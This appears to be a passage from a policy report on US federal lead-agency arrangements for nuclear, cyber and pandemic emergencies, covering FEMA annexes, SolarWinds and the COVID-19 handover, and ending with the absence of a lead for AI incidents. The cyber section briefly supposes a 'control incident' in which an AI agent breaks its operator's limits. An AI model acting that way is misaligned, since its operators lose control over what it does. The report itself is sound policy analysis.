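The Energy Department later hands the center over to EPA, when the work has shifted mainly to cleanup and recovery. FEMA says the conditions for this handover are "difficult to specify in advance", so the department and EPA settle them during the incident. The timing matters because the department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which supplies many of the specialists, would struggle to keep working for more than about a week without substantial help and may also have to deal with threats elsewhere.

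A separate team from EPA, the Agriculture Department, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the measurements to recommend what people should do about food, water and livestock, but it makes no decisions.

### When the incident may be deliberate

The federal government treats any possible terrorist incident as an actual one until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI Director, determines otherwise. This lets investigators secure evidence and look for a second attack while the cause is still uncertain.

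FEMA separates investigating the incident from protecting the public. The FBI leads the investigation and the search for suspects and weapons. Its bomb technicians are responsible for disabling any device, with scientific support from the Energy Department. If the incident is deliberate, DHS, through FEMA, leads the rest of the federal response, including shelter, medical help and support for the states.

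The two sides work from different command posts but exchange staff. Near the scene, an FBI On-Scene Commander runs a Joint Operations Center, which includes emergency managers from FEMA, the state and other organisations. The FBI also convenes a Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group at its headquarters. Within that group, FEMA runs a unit that identifies risks to the public and recommends ways to reduce the harm, including sheltering and evacuation, while taking account of law enforcement operations. The FBI commander keeps authority over law enforcement throughout, and the other agencies continue to lead their own work.

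Saving lives comes first, but the presumption of terrorism makes the response harder. The scene becomes a federal crime scene, and evacuees may be witnesses. Agencies must get the Attorney General's approval for public statements about the incident. FEMA says elsewhere in the annex that clear and timely public information is critical to saving lives, so any delay in approval could do harm.

The presumption may also change the lead agency. The NRC leads after an accident at a commercial reactor, but DHS and FEMA lead after sabotage there. If an explosion could be either, the presumption seems to mean that DHS and FEMA should lead at first, probably with the NRC still overseeing the operator. FEMA does not describe how the lead would return to the NRC if the FBI later ruled out a deliberate act.

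### Three Mile Island and the first federal plans

On March 28, 1979, a loss of cooling water led to a partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The NRC's own inquiry found that the lack of a clear federal plan for who should do what had delayed the government's response, according to *Further Actions Needed To Improve Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Powerplants* (1984), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The inquiry also found that EPA and federal health officials had begun measuring radiation without a request from the Energy Department, the NRC or the state.

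A presidential commission on the accident recommended that one federal agency should plan for such emergencies and manage the response. Congress required a federal plan in 1980, and President Carter gave FEMA the job of writing it. The NRC meanwhile changed its rules for power plants. Each operator now has to submit the emergency plans of nearby state and local governments, according to NRC's *Federal, State, Tribal, and Local Responsibilities*. Under a current agreement with the NRC, FEMA assesses whether those plans are adequate.

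FEMA's early planning split the lead. The NRC would manage federal work at the plant, and FEMA would coordinate federal help outside it. Officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies tested the communications for this in October 1982. GAO reported four major problems:

- FEMA and the NRC did not follow the notification procedures, so some agencies began to respond with partial or outdated information.
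- The NRC did not tell FEMA what had caused the emergency or how it might affect people nearby.
- FEMA did not coordinate the response as it was supposed to, and other agencies did not keep FEMA informed.
- The draft guidance had no arrangement for coordinating what headquarters told the public and Congress.

The NRC rejected several of these criticisms. It questioned why FEMA needed to know the cause of the emergency, and said it did not have to consult other agencies about protecting the public if it did not need their advice. The two agencies evidently disagreed about what FEMA's coordinating role involved. FEMA later said it had changed the guidance and agreed on joint procedures with the NRC.

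A 1982 regional exercise at the Trojan plant in Oregon had more basic problems. FEMA and several other agencies had to share one telephone at the operator's emergency center. FEMA thought the operator resented the presence of any agency except the NRC.

GAO was concerned that FEMA could only ask other agencies to cooperate. Several planned to act under their own authority without waiting for a request. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether one agency should control the federal response and have the power to require regular exercises. Wisconsin also wanted a firmer arrangement, because the state could not easily plan its response without knowing how federal agencies would organise theirs.

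The Energy Department and the NRC disagreed with GAO. The department argued that the agency that owned, authorised or regulated a facility would already have considerable authority to direct federal work there. The NRC thought another layer of management would not help. These arguments are persuasive for the reactor itself, where FEMA has little expertise, but much weaker for the area around the plant, because GAO found that the NRC would do little to coordinate other agencies there.

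### From the 1996 plan to the 2023 annex

FEMA published the first complete plan in November 1985 and replaced it with the *Federal Radiological Emergency Response Plan (FRERP); Operational Plan* (1996). Seventeen agencies wrote the 1996 plan together. It put a Lead Federal Agency in charge of coordinating the overall response, while FEMA coordinated support that did not involve radiation. Illinois pointed out that this departed from the older idea of FEMA as the clearing house for all requests for help, and FEMA agreed.

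The states still worried that federal agencies would act without them. Nevada complained that, during an exercise, Energy Department and EPA staff had gone door to door in the town of Rachel and ordered an evacuation without telling state or local officials. Nevada said only the governor could give such an order. The interagency committee behind the plan replied that the text already recognised the leading role of states and local governments.

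DHS gained a larger role after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under the annex to the 2004 National Response Plan, it was responsible for overall coordination of all nationally significant nuclear and radiological incidents, according to *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the NRP*, an archived EPA web page. A new version of the annex followed in 2008 to accompany the National Response Framework.

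The next version was FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plans* (2016), which described the lead as the agency with "primary authority". In 2023 FEMA returned to its 1996 term, Lead Federal Agency, and replaced a separate 2009 plan for improvised nuclear weapons. FEMA reminded planners to stop using the 1996 plan, which the National Response Plan had first replaced in 2004.

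The names have changed, but the current rule is almost the same as the one the Energy Department defended to GAO in 1984. At commercial plants, the NRC and FEMA can still split the lead at the plant fence. The main change is that officials now have a detailed table to consult, so they should rarely need to argue about which agency to call first.

### Recent exercises

The Department of Energy holds a large radiological exercise every two or three years. The one in March 2025, Cobalt Magnet, simulated an accident at a fictional nuclear plant in southeast Michigan. *Exercise Update* (2026), a slide deck from the department's Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), describes it as the largest and most complex US exercise of its kind. More than 3,000 people from over 100 organisations took part during the seven days.

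The fictional plant declared an alert and a site area emergency on Friday. Radiation escaped the following Monday, and a second release on Tuesday drifted across Lake Erie into Ontario. The scenario involved three US states, a Canadian province and federal agencies on both sides of the border.

Evaluators collected more than 1,800 observations. They identified ten best practices and nine areas for improvement in operational coordination, and seven best practices and ten areas for improvement in situational assessment, which covers how responders gather and share information about the incident. An earlier set of slides, NNSS's *Exercise Updates* (2025), called for clearer procedures for when radiation crosses state or international borders.

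These results are fairly encouraging about cooperation, but they provide little evidence about whether the right agency was in charge. The evaluators grouped their findings by type of problem instead of by agency so that the analysis would remain useful if the government reorganised. They also sent problems within a single agency to that agency's own review.

Recovery has been practiced less than the emergency phase. When GAO surveyed cities and states about recovering from a radiological or nuclear attack, almost all wanted a national disaster recovery strategy to fix gaps and overlaps in federal guidance. All but three of the cities wanted more guidance on matters such as cleanup standards and radioactive waste. FEMA has since published a National Disaster Recovery Framework, which the 2023 annex uses for long-term work such as housing and decontamination.

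## Who leads in a cyber incident?

Three agencies each lead one part of the federal response to a cyber incident. The FBI leads the investigation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, leads technical help for the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. They work at the same time, and none of them can give the others orders.

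President Obama set up this arrangement in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41, published as the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). The directive is an instruction to federal agencies and gives them no new legal authority, so any power they have over private companies has to come from other laws.

Obama defined a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers, networks, the infrastructure they control or the information they hold. The definition does not require an attacker, and an exploitable security flaw may count. A control incident, in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits, would qualify only if it created this kind of danger.

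### Three tasks and three leads

| Task | Lead | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force | Collect evidence, identify the attacker, find other victims and disrupt the attack |
| Asset response | DHS, now through CISA | Help victims protect and repair their systems, and work out who else is at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analyse the threat, identify gaps in knowledge and help weaken the attacker's capabilities |

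In 2016, Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 41 put the Justice Department in charge of investigating serious cyber incidents, partly because a foreign government might be behind any of them. It put DHS in charge of helping victims protect their systems. DHS did this through an operations center that later became part of CISA, which Congress created in 2018.

Some of the FBI's and CISA's work overlaps, since both talk to the victim, explain what help is available and pass on intelligence. Whichever agency first learns of an incident must quickly notify the others. Departments responsible for particular industries, such as the Treasury for banks and the Department of Energy for electricity, also take part. The Defense Department handles both threat and asset response on its own network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' networks.

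The FBI and CISA have much less power over a private company than the Coast Guard has over the owner of a leaking ship. CISA can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can generally only advise companies. The FBI usually needs the company's consent or a court order. In April 2021 it obtained a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States, often before the owners knew about it. Legally, this was threat response, although removing an intruder's tools from a victim's computer looks a lot like asset response.

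### What the affected organisation keeps

A company that suffers a cyber incident remains in charge of its own business. It keeps its operations going, deals with financial losses and legal liability, makes any required disclosures, and speaks to its employees, reporters and Congress. The federal government typically stays out of this work.

Federal responders also generally let the company decide when to tell the public and other companies. If the government has a significant interest in making a statement, it coordinates with the company as far as possible. This policy probably makes companies more willing to ask for help, but it also leaves the timing of a warning partly to an organisation that may have commercial reasons to wait, just as BP had reasons to keep estimates of its oil spill low.

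When the victim is a federal agency, that agency has primary responsibility for a fourth task, managing the effects on its own operations, customers and staff. It also decides when to restart its systems, according to the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive*, which contains the detailed procedures. If the incident affects several agencies or services to the public, the White House budget office and the leads for threat and asset response must send the agency that owns the systems a joint written recommendation on restarting them, but that agency still makes the decision.

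### How serious is the incident?

Federal agencies grade cyber incidents on a six-level scale called the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the Obama administration released the scale with the directive and that CISA included it in a 2024 draft of the national response plan.

| Level | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 5, emergency (black) | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure on a wide scale, the stability of the government or American lives |
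| 4, severe (red) | Likely to have significant consequences for public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3, high (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of these |
| 2, medium (yellow) | May affect one of these |
| 1, low (green) | Unlikely to affect any of these |
| 0, baseline (white) | Unconfirmed or insignificant |

An incident at level 3 or above is a "significant cyber incident". The three agencies have the same tasks as in smaller incidents, but the formal arrangements for national coordination also apply. Separate rules for federal networks require agencies to classify some breaches as major incidents, which automatically count as significant.

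The schema contains no figures for money lost or computers affected, so officials have to judge whether an effect is "demonstrable" or "significant", often before they know how far an intruder has got. CISA also scores incidents from 0 to 100, using factors such as the type of information affected and how easily the victim can recover. The score helps CISA decide which incidents to deal with first, but many of the inputs are estimates.

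### Forming a Unified Coordination Group

In a significant incident, the agencies coordinate mainly through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Such a group forms in any of three situations:

- the White House directs it, through the Principals or Deputies Committee of the National Security Council or through the Cyber Response Group, a committee of senior officials from the main agencies;
- two or more agencies that generally sit on the Cyber Response Group ask for it;
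- a significant incident affects infrastructure that DHS has identified as so important that a cyber incident there could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

A victim cannot set up a group, and a single agency normally cannot either. The third route needs no request, which is useful if agencies are slow to recognise how serious an incident is.

The group normally consists of the three leads and the departments responsible for the affected industries. It can also include states, companies and foreign governments. Its members share information, agree on priorities and coordinate public statements. If the incident also causes physical damage, they form a combined group with the officials handling that damage under the National Response Framework.

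As in other Unified Coordination Groups, no member can command another agency's staff, so disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group and then, if necessary, to the Deputies Committee. The Unified Coordination Group dissolves when its members no longer need the extra coordination, or when one agency can handle what remains. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days.

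### The 2004 annex and the national plan

DHS had already divided the work by task in the Cyber Incident Annex to the 2004 National Response Plan. It named itself, the Justice Department and the Defense Department as coordinating agencies. DHS was to issue warnings and help with technical recovery, the Justice Department was to investigate, and the Defense Department was to defend military networks and contribute intelligence about attacks. The three worked together through the National Cyber Response Coordination Group.

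Obama's directive replaced the rules for that group. It also gave each task one lead and moved the lead for intelligence to the Director of National Intelligence. The directive listed the ways a coordination group could be formed, which made it more precise than the 2004 arrangements, under which much depended on whether DHS considered an incident nationally significant.

The annex has no clear successor. Congress told DHS in 2015 to keep a cyber annex up to date, but FEMA no longer lists one. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan serves most of the same purpose. DHS first drafted that plan in 2009 and finished it only after Obama's directive, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The final text is dated December 2016, and DHS released it in January 2017.

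The 2016 plan predates both CISA and the National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021. In a fact sheet, CISA (2023) promised an updated plan by the end of 2024. It has released only a draft for public comment, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), which came out that December with a warning that the text did not represent the government's final position.

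The comment period on the draft closed on February 14, 2025. CISA does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and Matthews still treats the draft as the latest update, so the 2016 plan still seems to be current. The draft keeps the same division between the FBI, CISA and the intelligence officials, so the delay has little effect on who leads.

### The SolarWinds response

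The agencies used these arrangements in December 2020, after hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into federal networks through SolarWinds, a Texas software company. The hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. About 18,000 customers received the infected updates, but the hackers broke into only a small fraction of those customers' networks.

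| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 8, 2020 | The security company FireEye announces that hackers have stolen some of its tools. |
| December 13 | FireEye reveals the infected updates. CISA orders civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. |
| December 16 | The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announce a Unified Coordination Group. |
| January 5, 2021 | The group, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA), says the hackers are probably Russian. |
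| February 10 | The White House says that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, is leading the response. |
| February 17 | Neuberger says the hackers compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. |
| April 15 | The United States formally blames the SVR and imposes sanctions on Russia. |
| April 19 | Neuberger announces that the group is standing down. |

The initial division of work was clear, and the group formed within three days of the discovery. CISA could act sooner because it already had the authority to order civilian agencies to disconnect the software. But good coordination could not make up for the agencies' failure to detect the intrusion, which a private company found months after the first infected updates went out.

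It was less clear who led the response. In February 2021 the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, wrote to the agencies that their response had been "disjointed and disorganized". They asked for one leader with the authority to set priorities and direct resources. The White House replied that Neuberger was already doing this, which suggests that even senators who followed the issue closely had not known who was in charge.

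In January 2022, GAO reviewed the response and the response to a separate attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Agencies told GAO that a central forum had improved coordination among themselves and with companies. They also said that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and that some agencies had not kept enough data for investigators. These findings support having a coordination group, but the group evidently did not remove the barriers between its members.

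DHS's inspector general found in 2023 that CISA did not have enough staff, secure workspace or backup communications during the SolarWinds response. Responders need backup communications because intruders may be reading their email.

President Biden ordered a new Cyber Safety Review Board to examine the SolarWinds attack first. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never published a full investigation of SolarWinds.

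### CISA in November 2026

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, sent the agency's leaders internal guidance on November 2, 2026. He listed leading national cyber defense and protecting key infrastructure among the top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). He also wanted the agency to disrupt significant threats, reduce weaknesses that many organisations share, and understand how a failure in one kind of infrastructure could spread to others.

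*CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the guidance also sets out what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. Andersen borrowed some of the guidance's terms from military and intelligence planning, where staff often agree in advance on what their commander must hear about. Agreeing on this in advance could speed up decisions in a crisis, but the guidance does not change who leads, because a memo from CISA's director cannot bind the FBI or override a presidential directive.

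CISA may have trouble doing all this with its current staff. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agency lost about a third of its workforce during the first year of the second Trump administration. DHS promised in June 2026 to fill about 600 jobs there, and in September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. The shortage also matters for AI incidents because CISA is one of the candidates to lead the response to them.

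For now, CISA also depends heavily on voluntary reports. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA finishes the necessary rule. CISA expected to finish it by September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but in November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). In the meantime, CISA has added more technical detail to its reporting form. By contrast, a company that spills oil has to call the National Response Center as soon as it knows about the spill.

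### Is it better to have one lead?

One reason to divide leadership by task is that the agencies have different skills and legal powers. FBI agents can obtain warrants and make arrests, while CISA's engineers know how to repair networks. Putting either agency in charge of the other's work would not give it the other's skills, and giving it the other's powers would take an act of Congress. A company may also speak more freely to CISA, which does not prosecute anyone.

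Dividing the work by task also lets the government start responding before it knows the cause. At a nuclear plant, the lead agency may change if an apparent accident turns out to be sabotage. In a cyber incident, the FBI and CISA keep the same tasks whether the culprit is a foreign spy, a criminal or a careless employee. This is an advantage because identifying an attacker can take months.

Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, also argued that the directive would help victims who ask, "who do I call for help?", MeriTalk reported. In practice, victims can call at least two agencies, the FBI and CISA. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, in May 2021, the company contacted the FBI but not CISA. The FBI brought CISA in, fulfilling its duty to notify other agencies. But CISA's then-acting director told senators he did not think the company would have contacted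 CISA on its own.

The main objection is that nobody below the White House can settle a conflict between the tasks. Investigators may want to watch an intruder quietly when the victim wants the intruder out. In July 2021 a criminal group locked the computers of up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. The Washington Post later reported that the FBI had secretly obtained the key to unlock them but held it back for almost three weeks while it planned an operation against the group. The group went offline before the FBI could act. FBI Director Christopher Wray said that agencies had made such decisions together. A single lead might therefore have chosen the same course, but the businesses would at least have known whom to hold responsible.

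Large incidents have still tended to end up with one leader. The White House put Neuberger in charge of the SolarWinds response, and it chose the Department of Energy to lead on Colonial Pipeline, where the most urgent problem was the fuel supply. The division by task seems to work well for the technical work, which makes up most of the response. It works much less well for choosing between the agencies' priorities, which requires a senior White House official with the time and standing to decide.

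That role is unsettled. Obama's directive relied on a White House cybersecurity coordinator, a post the first Trump administration abolished in 2018. The National Cyber Director has since taken on much of the work. Geller (2026) reports in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross, who held that post in 2026, is leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security. The biggest goal of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a new industry coalition, is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller (2026) in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*.

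## What happens when no plan names a lead, or the lead changes midway?

If no law or plan names a lead agency, the President can name one, or the agencies involved can agree on one. President Obama set out this rule in Presidential Policy Directive 44, "Enhancing Domestic Incident Response", on November 7, 2016. A President can also replace a lead agency that a plan has named. President Trump did this in March 2020, when he moved the lead on COVID-19 from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to FEMA, about two months after the first known American case.

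### The problem behind the directive

The response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, showed how confusing it could be when no department could command the others. At a Senate hearing that November, Senator Barbara Mikulski asked "who really is in charge" of the decontamination. Christine Todd Whitman, the head of EPA, replied that the White House Office of Homeland Security had overall responsibility, but that a local coordinator was in charge at each site. On Capitol Hill, that coordinator was the Sergeant at Arms of the House or the Senate.

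The Capitol Police Board eventually hired an outside consultant to run the response there. The government already had a plan that divided the work between the FBI and FEMA, but most responders did not realise it could help them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026).

President Bush's 2003 directive made the Secretary of Homeland Security the default coordinator. Robert Roller, a FEMA planning official writing in a personal capacity in Domestic Preparedness, argues that this did not work well either. When a new strain of influenza spread in 2009, HHS was the lead agency, but the Senate had not yet confirmed its secretary, so Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, spoke for the government. HHS officials kept their own legal powers and did not report to her, which made the response harder to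 coordinate.

Roller says officials concluded from these incidents and the 2014 Ebola response that a major incident needs a single lead agency under an accountable cabinet secretary, and that this should be the agency with the most legal authority over that type of incident.

### What the directive requires

Obama's directive applies to incidents without a Stafford Act declaration, except military operations. It gives no agency new legal powers. FEMA took its list of a lead agency's duties almost word for word from the directive. Those duties range from appointing a senior official to acting as public spokesperson.

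The directive also tries to make sure the lead agency has people who know how to run a large response. FEMA must be ready to help if the head of the lead agency asks or the President orders it, and the lead agency normally reimburses FEMA. FEMA's help is useful to an agency that knows its subject well but rarely manages emergencies. FEMA can reduce that help if it needs the staff for its own legal duties, so a lead agency may get less support during a bad hurricane season.

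FEMA does this kind of work fairly often, and deployed eleven times in 2022 and 2023 for disasters without a declaration. One deployment followed the derailment of a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. EPA worked with the state from the start, and FEMA later sent a senior official and a regional team to help with coordination and visit families. President Biden turned down Ohio's request for a major disaster declaration. Many residents were angry about the federal response, but the dispute was not really over who led it, because EPA already had that role under the National Contingency Plan.

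The directive was unclassified, but for its first six years the White House gave it only to a small group of agencies, so many of the people who were supposed to follow it could not read it. In their report for Congress, *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022) had to rely on FEMA's description of the directive. It became generally available around November 2022, when Domestic Preparedness (2022) published Roller's article.

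Obama also left Bush's directive in place. If the President chooses DHS as the lead agency, both directives apply, and they set different expectations for DHS and the agencies supporting it. Roller suggests revising the older one.

Directive 44 still appears to be in force, as the Congressional Research Service described it as current policy in June 2026. But a March 2025 executive order put Bush's directive and Obama's earlier directive on national preparedness under review, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Changes to either directive could affect how Directive 44 works. So could changes to FEMA, which a presidential council proposed to reform in May 2026.

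### HHS and the Biological Incident Annex

Disease outbreaks are a good test of advance planning because the government had named a lead agency long before COVID-19. Under the Public Health Service Act, the Secretary of HHS "shall lead all Federal public health and medical response" to public health emergencies. An earlier *Biological Incident Annex* to the National Response Framework also made HHS the primary agency for public health and medical work, whether the cause was natural or a terrorist attack.

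The Department of Homeland Security's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plans* (2017) was the version in place when COVID-19 began. It defined a biological incident as one that could overwhelm state and local resources and for which HHS, after consulting other agencies, decided that help from across the government was or would be necessary. The definition therefore relied on HHS's judgment rather than a set number of cases or deaths.

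HHS's legal role covers only the public health and medical part of the response. A severe pandemic also closes schools, interrupts trade and strains state budgets, and HHS has little power over these. FEMA's 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan named HHS as the lead agency for the whole federal response. The version HHS and FEMA adapted for COVID-19 did the same, but allowed HHS to ask FEMA to coordinate the overall effort while HHS kept the medical lead. The planners had therefore considered sharing the lead, but not FEMA taking it over.

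Federal agencies had practised for outbreaks many times, but their roles were still unclear. GAO counted 74 biological exercises involving several agencies between 2009 and 2019, HSToday reported. In a draft report on a 2019 influenza pandemic exercise, HHS found that participants "lacked clarity" about the federal agencies' roles. Officials therefore knew about the problem only months before they faced it in a real pandemic.

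A newer annex has replaced the 2017 version and covers biological incidents of any cause or size, according to the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*. FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) extends the planning to poisons that living things produce.

### Ebola in 2014

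On September 30, 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS, confirmed the first Ebola case diagnosed in the United States. The patient had flown from Liberia to Dallas, where a hospital first sent him home with suspected sinusitis. He died on October 8, and two nurses who had treated him caught the disease.

On October 17, 2014, Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the Ebola response from the White House. He also appointed a FEMA coordinator to make sure federal help in Dallas met the most urgent needs. CDC had the medical expertise, but the response also involved airport screening, border controls and American troops in West Africa. FEMA helped set up screening at five airports and led planning for an outbreak in Mexico or Central America that might spread north.

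Critics complained that Klain had no medical background. The White House answered that it already had doctors and needed someone who could get departments to work together. That is a fair description of the job, but it doesn't explain why the existing arrangements could not do it. Representative Bennie Thompson raised this problem at a hearing in November 2015, saying that leadership had seemed to move between the White House, CDC and the National Institutes of Health, although several directives and the National Response Framework already provided structures that officials could have used.

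It is hard to tell whether Klain's appointment made much difference to the outbreak in the United States. The two nurses fell ill before he took the job, and nobody else caught Ebola in the country afterwards. But Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who already have symptoms, so hospitals can usually contain it once they recognise it. The outbreak showed how quickly the government could organise itself, but not whether that organisation could handle a disease spreading through the whole country.

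### COVID-19 and the move to FEMA

Leadership of the COVID-19 response changed several times in early 2020. Lee and colleagues give the main dates.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| January 29, 2020 | Trump announces the White House Coronavirus Task Force, led by Alex Azar, the Secretary of HHS. |
| January 31 | Azar declares a public health emergency. |
| February 26 | Trump puts Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the whole federal response. Azar remains chairman of the task force. |
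| March 13 | Trump declares a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act but keeps HHS as the lead agency. |
| March 18–19 | Trump and Pence make FEMA the lead agency. HHS keeps the public health and medical work. |
| March 20 | FEMA and HHS set up a Unified Coordination Group. |
| May–June | HHS takes back oversight of the remaining working groups so that FEMA can prepare for hurricanes. |
| January 20, 2021 | President Biden creates a White House COVID-19 Response Team, coordinated by Jeffrey Zients. |

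Until mid-March, FEMA supported HHS under Directive 44, mostly with planning, reports and analysis of supplies. In early March, it was not on the White House task force or preparing for a Stafford Act declaration. FEMA declined a House subcommittee's invitation to testify about the response because it did not think it had much to say. On March 13, HHS released the adapted pandemic plan, which named HHS as the lead agency and was out of date within a week.

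The government did not explain the change very clearly. Trump was due to describe FEMA's role to governors on March 19 but did not, Bloomberg Law reported. FEMA said that day that it was coordinating the response on behalf of HHS and the White House. Two days later, FEMA (2020) said that it led federal operations on behalf of the task force, which oversaw the whole response. *Coordinating the Federal Response*, a DHS web page, said that Pence had designated FEMA "to lead the federal response". A governor looking for ventilators could reasonably have called FEMA, HHS or the Vice President's office.

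Reporters also had trouble finding out what FEMA was doing. In the days before the change, FEMA officials would not give them a single concrete example of the agency's work beyond planning, according to *Where has FEMA been during coronavirus response?* (Folmer and Margolin, 2020).

The move also caused difficulties. HHS transferred eight task forces, on subjects such as testing and medical supplies, to FEMA's national coordination center. These groups did not match the center's usual units, so the two structures worked side by side. GAO wrote that the new Unified Coordination Group had three principal members, while FEMA later listed four.

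### What the reviews found

FEMA's *Initial Assessment Report* (2021), which covers the agency's own work from January to September 2020, concluded that existing plans had not allowed for FEMA to lead in a pandemic and that this had made its response less effective. FEMA also reported that headquarters staff did not clearly understand what the Unified Coordination Group or the groups transferred from HHS were responsible for. Some of its regional offices had no pandemic plans.

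GAO also found confusion outside the federal government. One local public health official called the early federal response "incoherent, confusing, and uncoordinated". GAO thought conflicting messages from the White House task force and federal agencies might have contributed to this. It also found that the later transfer of supply work from FEMA back to HHS was unclear. In September 2020 it recommended that HHS work with FEMA to clarify who was responsible for medical supplies, but HHS had not fully done so a year later, according to Lee and colleagues.

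FEMA was more positive about the task force itself, saying the task force had worked effectively with senior FEMA officials. But daily contact with the White House created extra work for FEMA, which had to keep its messages to its staff and the states consistent.

Giving FEMA a large role made sense because it already had staff in many state emergency offices, and the Stafford Act gave it money and the power to issue mission assignments. By the end of 2021 it had spent about $90 billion from the Disaster Relief Fund on the pandemic. California's emergency director told Congress that FEMA had been "incredibly responsive", considering how late it took over. Representative Xochitl Torres Small also criticised the delay, saying it had put FEMA at a disadvantage.

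However, Trump did not have to make FEMA the lead agency to use its money and staff. In 2000, President Clinton declared emergencies in New York and New Jersey because of West Nile virus, and CDC still led the response. Trump's March 13 declaration set up a similar arrangement, with FEMA coordinating disaster aid while HHS led overall. Keeping that arrangement would probably have caused less disruption than changing the lead agency, but it lasted less than a week, so there is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

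### Did naming a lead in advance help?

Having a designated lead probably helped at the start. In January 2020, nobody had to work out which department should act first, and Azar declared a public health emergency eleven days after the first known case. HHS and FEMA could also adapt an existing plan instead of writing a new one. But CDC would have started work anyway, because responding to new diseases is its normal job. The time saved is unknown, because there is no similar outbreak without a designated lead for comparison.

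HHS's position as lead agency weakened once the White House became closely involved. Obama appointed Klain 17 days after CDC confirmed the Dallas Ebola case, and Trump put Pence in charge 37 days after the first known US COVID-19 case. The White House also put one of its own officials in charge of the SolarWinds response. Presidents get much of the blame when an emergency goes badly, so they have a strong reason to choose someone close to them, who can also settle disputes between departments.

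Planners could have expected this. Obama's staff had written a guide to outbreaks for White House officials, which a blog later reposted as *Pandemic Playbook* (2021). The staff meant the guide to complement the Biological Incident Annex and included sample documents for the meetings officials should hold at each stage. But the plans that named HHS as the lead agency did not provide for a task force under the Vice President, so officials had to work out the task force's relationship with HHS and FEMA during the pandemic.

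Experts disagree about who should lead next time. The International Association of Emergency Managers wanted FEMA to coordinate the federal response to every kind of hazard. The National Homeland Security Consortium, which brings together state, local and private organisations, made a similar proposal, but at least one member thought public health agencies should lead in a public health disaster. Before COVID-19, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group, recommended that the Vice President lead federal work on biological threats. Pence's appointment partly matched this proposal, although the commission had wanted a permanent White House council that would prepare before an outbreak. His experience suggests that putting a senior official in charge is not enough to keep agencies' messages consistent.

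Many of the failures in 2020 had little to do with who was in charge. CDC's first test kits were faulty, which set laboratories back several weeks in February. The national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while federal officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. FEMA usually moves supplies and people from unaffected places to a disaster area, but COVID-19 affected every state at once, along with many of the foreign factories that made medical supplies. A clearer lead could have reduced the contradictory advice and perhaps distributed the available masks better, but it could not have made up the shortage in March.

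Staffing was another limit. FEMA was managing major disasters in every state at the same time, and its national coordination center stayed at its highest level of activity for a record 426 days. More recently, GAO found that only 12 percent of FEMA's incident management staff were available when the 2025 hurricane season began, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many experienced senior leaders had also left. An agency that suddenly has to lead a response under Directive 44 can still ask FEMA for help, but FEMA may have few people to send.

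## What federal arrangements exist for an AI incident today?

As of December 5, 2026, no public federal plan appears to name a lead agency for an emergency caused by an AI system. The federal government has a policy plan, two new task forces and voluntary commitments from six companies. Together they can collect reports, give advice and enforce the law, but none has the job of running a response.

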